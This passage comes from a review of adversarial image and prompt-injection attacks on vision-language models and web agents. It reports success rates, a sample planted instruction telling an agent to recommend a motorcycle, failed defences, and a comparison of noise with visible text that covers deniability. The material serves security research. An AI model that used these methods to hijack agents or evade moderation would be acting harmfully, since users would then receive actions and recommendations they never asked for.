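Sampling is a weak defence in this experiment. It also makes the agent less reliable. At temperature 1, the agent failed to reach the social media site in four out of five runs. Someone who wants a reliable agent will probably choose a low temperature, which also helps the attacker.

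### Choosing outputs the model already tends to give

Fixed answer lists and the language prior protected early VQA models from most absurd answers. Chen and colleagues never tested target captions very different from those their captioning model usually produced.

Wu, Shah and colleagues attacked an open captioner that supplies image descriptions to a web agent. Some of their target texts were long instructions instead of captions. One begins with "THIS IS VERY, VERY IMPORTANT!!!!!" and tells the agent to recommend a particular motorcycle whatever the user asked for. The captioner reproduced 11 of the 12 listed example targets exactly. Across the whole experiment, 92% of the captions contained the attacker's message, with pixel changes of about 16 gray levels.

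A model that writes free text has therefore lost the protection of the fixed list and most of the protection of the language prior, at least against an attacker with the weights. The prompt still affects how often an attack succeeds. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, CroPA forced "not sure" for 86% of questions about the particular image but only 17% of captioning prompts, where it would be a strange reply. However, strange replies are not reliably harder to force. Averaged over all prompts, the attack forced "metaphor" 87% of the time and "not sure" 55%, although "not sure" is the more natural reply. Luo and colleagues conclude that neither the meaning nor the length of the target explains the differences, but they tested only six targets in detail.

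Commercial models can also write any text, but transfer attacks mostly work by matching a picture's features, which is a poor way to specify an exact web address or a long instruction.

### From a wrong description to a wrong action

A false caption matters more when a software agent acts on it. Wu, Shah and colleagues built 200 tasks in VisualWebArena, a test environment with shopping, forum and classified-ad sites. The attacker is an ordinary seller or poster who can change one picture, which takes up less than 5% of the screenshot. The attacker may want to mislead the agent about an item, such as its colour or price, or make the agent do something the user didn't ask for, such as adding the item to the cart.

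The agent's main model was GPT-4o or another commercial model. Many such agents also use a separate captioner with public weights to describe the pictures on the page, and this gives the attacker a way in. With GPT-4o as the main model, the results were:

| What the attacker does | How the agent gets its captions | Attacker's goal achieved |
|---|---|---|
| White-box attack on the captioner | From the open captioner | 31% |
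| Transfer attack made on CLIP encoders | GPT-4o writes its own | 19% |
| Transfer attack made on CLIP encoders | No captions | 10% |
| Adds text to the listing | No captions | 40% |

On the older GPT-4V, the captioner attack achieved the attacker's goal 67% of the time. The conditions favoured the attacker, because every task began on the page with the altered picture and the researchers chose tasks that an agent could complete without an attack.

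Removing the captioner reduced the attack success rate from 31% to 10%. This drop combines two effects, since the attacker loses both the captions and access to a model with known weights. An agent built entirely on open models would still give the attacker known weights. In Aichberger and colleagues' experiment, the patch acts directly on the model that controls the computer.

Other defences had similar limits. A warning in the agent's instructions didn't help. Having GPT-4o caption each picture itself and overrule the open captioner reduced the captioner attack to almost nothing, but the transfer attack could corrupt 38% of GPT-4o's own captions. Adding an evaluator, which checks the agent's work and can ask for a second attempt, lowered the attack's success rate from 31% to 25% when the evaluator was given clean captions. When it was given the attacker's caption instead, the rate rose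 to 36%.

Aichberger and colleagues also tested a longer sequence in which the user asks for a summary of the latest posts, and the agent must open a browser and find the site before it encounters the patch. On screens not used to make the patch, the agent then wrote the attacker's program 67% of the time for one target and 42% for the other, at temperature 0. One patch also worked on three Llama models at once, after about 74,000 optimization steps, but it failed on a fourth model from the same series. As with CroPA, the attack transfers much better to new prompts than to new model weights.

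### Visible text as a simpler route

An attacker who can supply an image can also put written instructions in it. In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) placed readable instructions on physical objects and tested ten models on question answering, planning and navigation. The attack doesn't require access to the model's weights or gradients, or knowledge of the user's question. Its highest success rate was 98%, and it remained effective under changes in distance, viewpoint and lighting, which faint adversarial noise is least likely to survive.

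The web-agent results support the same conclusion. Adding text to a listing's description achieved the attacker's goal more often than altering its picture, even when the attacker had the captioner's weights. The two attacks require different access, but an ordinary seller normally controls both the description and the picture.

People and filters are less likely to catch noise than visible text. Wu, Shah and colleagues add that an attacker who uses noise can plausibly deny having done anything, which is difficult with a written instruction. Being hard to catch helps when a moderator reviews the pictures or software scans them for text, but much less when an agent works alone and nobody looks at the page. Visible text is probably the better choice for most attackers today, particularly against commercial models. Optimized noise makes most sense for an attacker who knows which open model the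 victim uses and needs the picture to look innocent.

### The assumptions then and now

| Assumption | In the experiments of 2017 to 2020 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker has the weights | Usually the whole model, sometimes only the encoder | Realistic for open models; still needed for exact text, as the failure on a fourth Llama model shows |
| The attacker knows the question | One run per question, except with feature matching | No longer needed with the weights; Luo and colleagues averaged 74% across prompts |
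| The model receives exact pixel values | Yes | Still important for faint noise; mild JPEG compression cut one attack from 92% to 6% in *Seeing No Evil* |
| Decoding is repeatable | Nearly always | No longer needed; Aichberger and colleagues reached 75% to 90% with sampling |
| The target is a usual output | Mostly; unsuitable answers rarely worked | No longer needed with the weights; Wu, Shah and colleagues forced long instructions through a captioner |
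| The result is only a wrong description | Yes | An agent may act on it; the captioner attack achieved its goal in 31% of tasks with GPT-4o |
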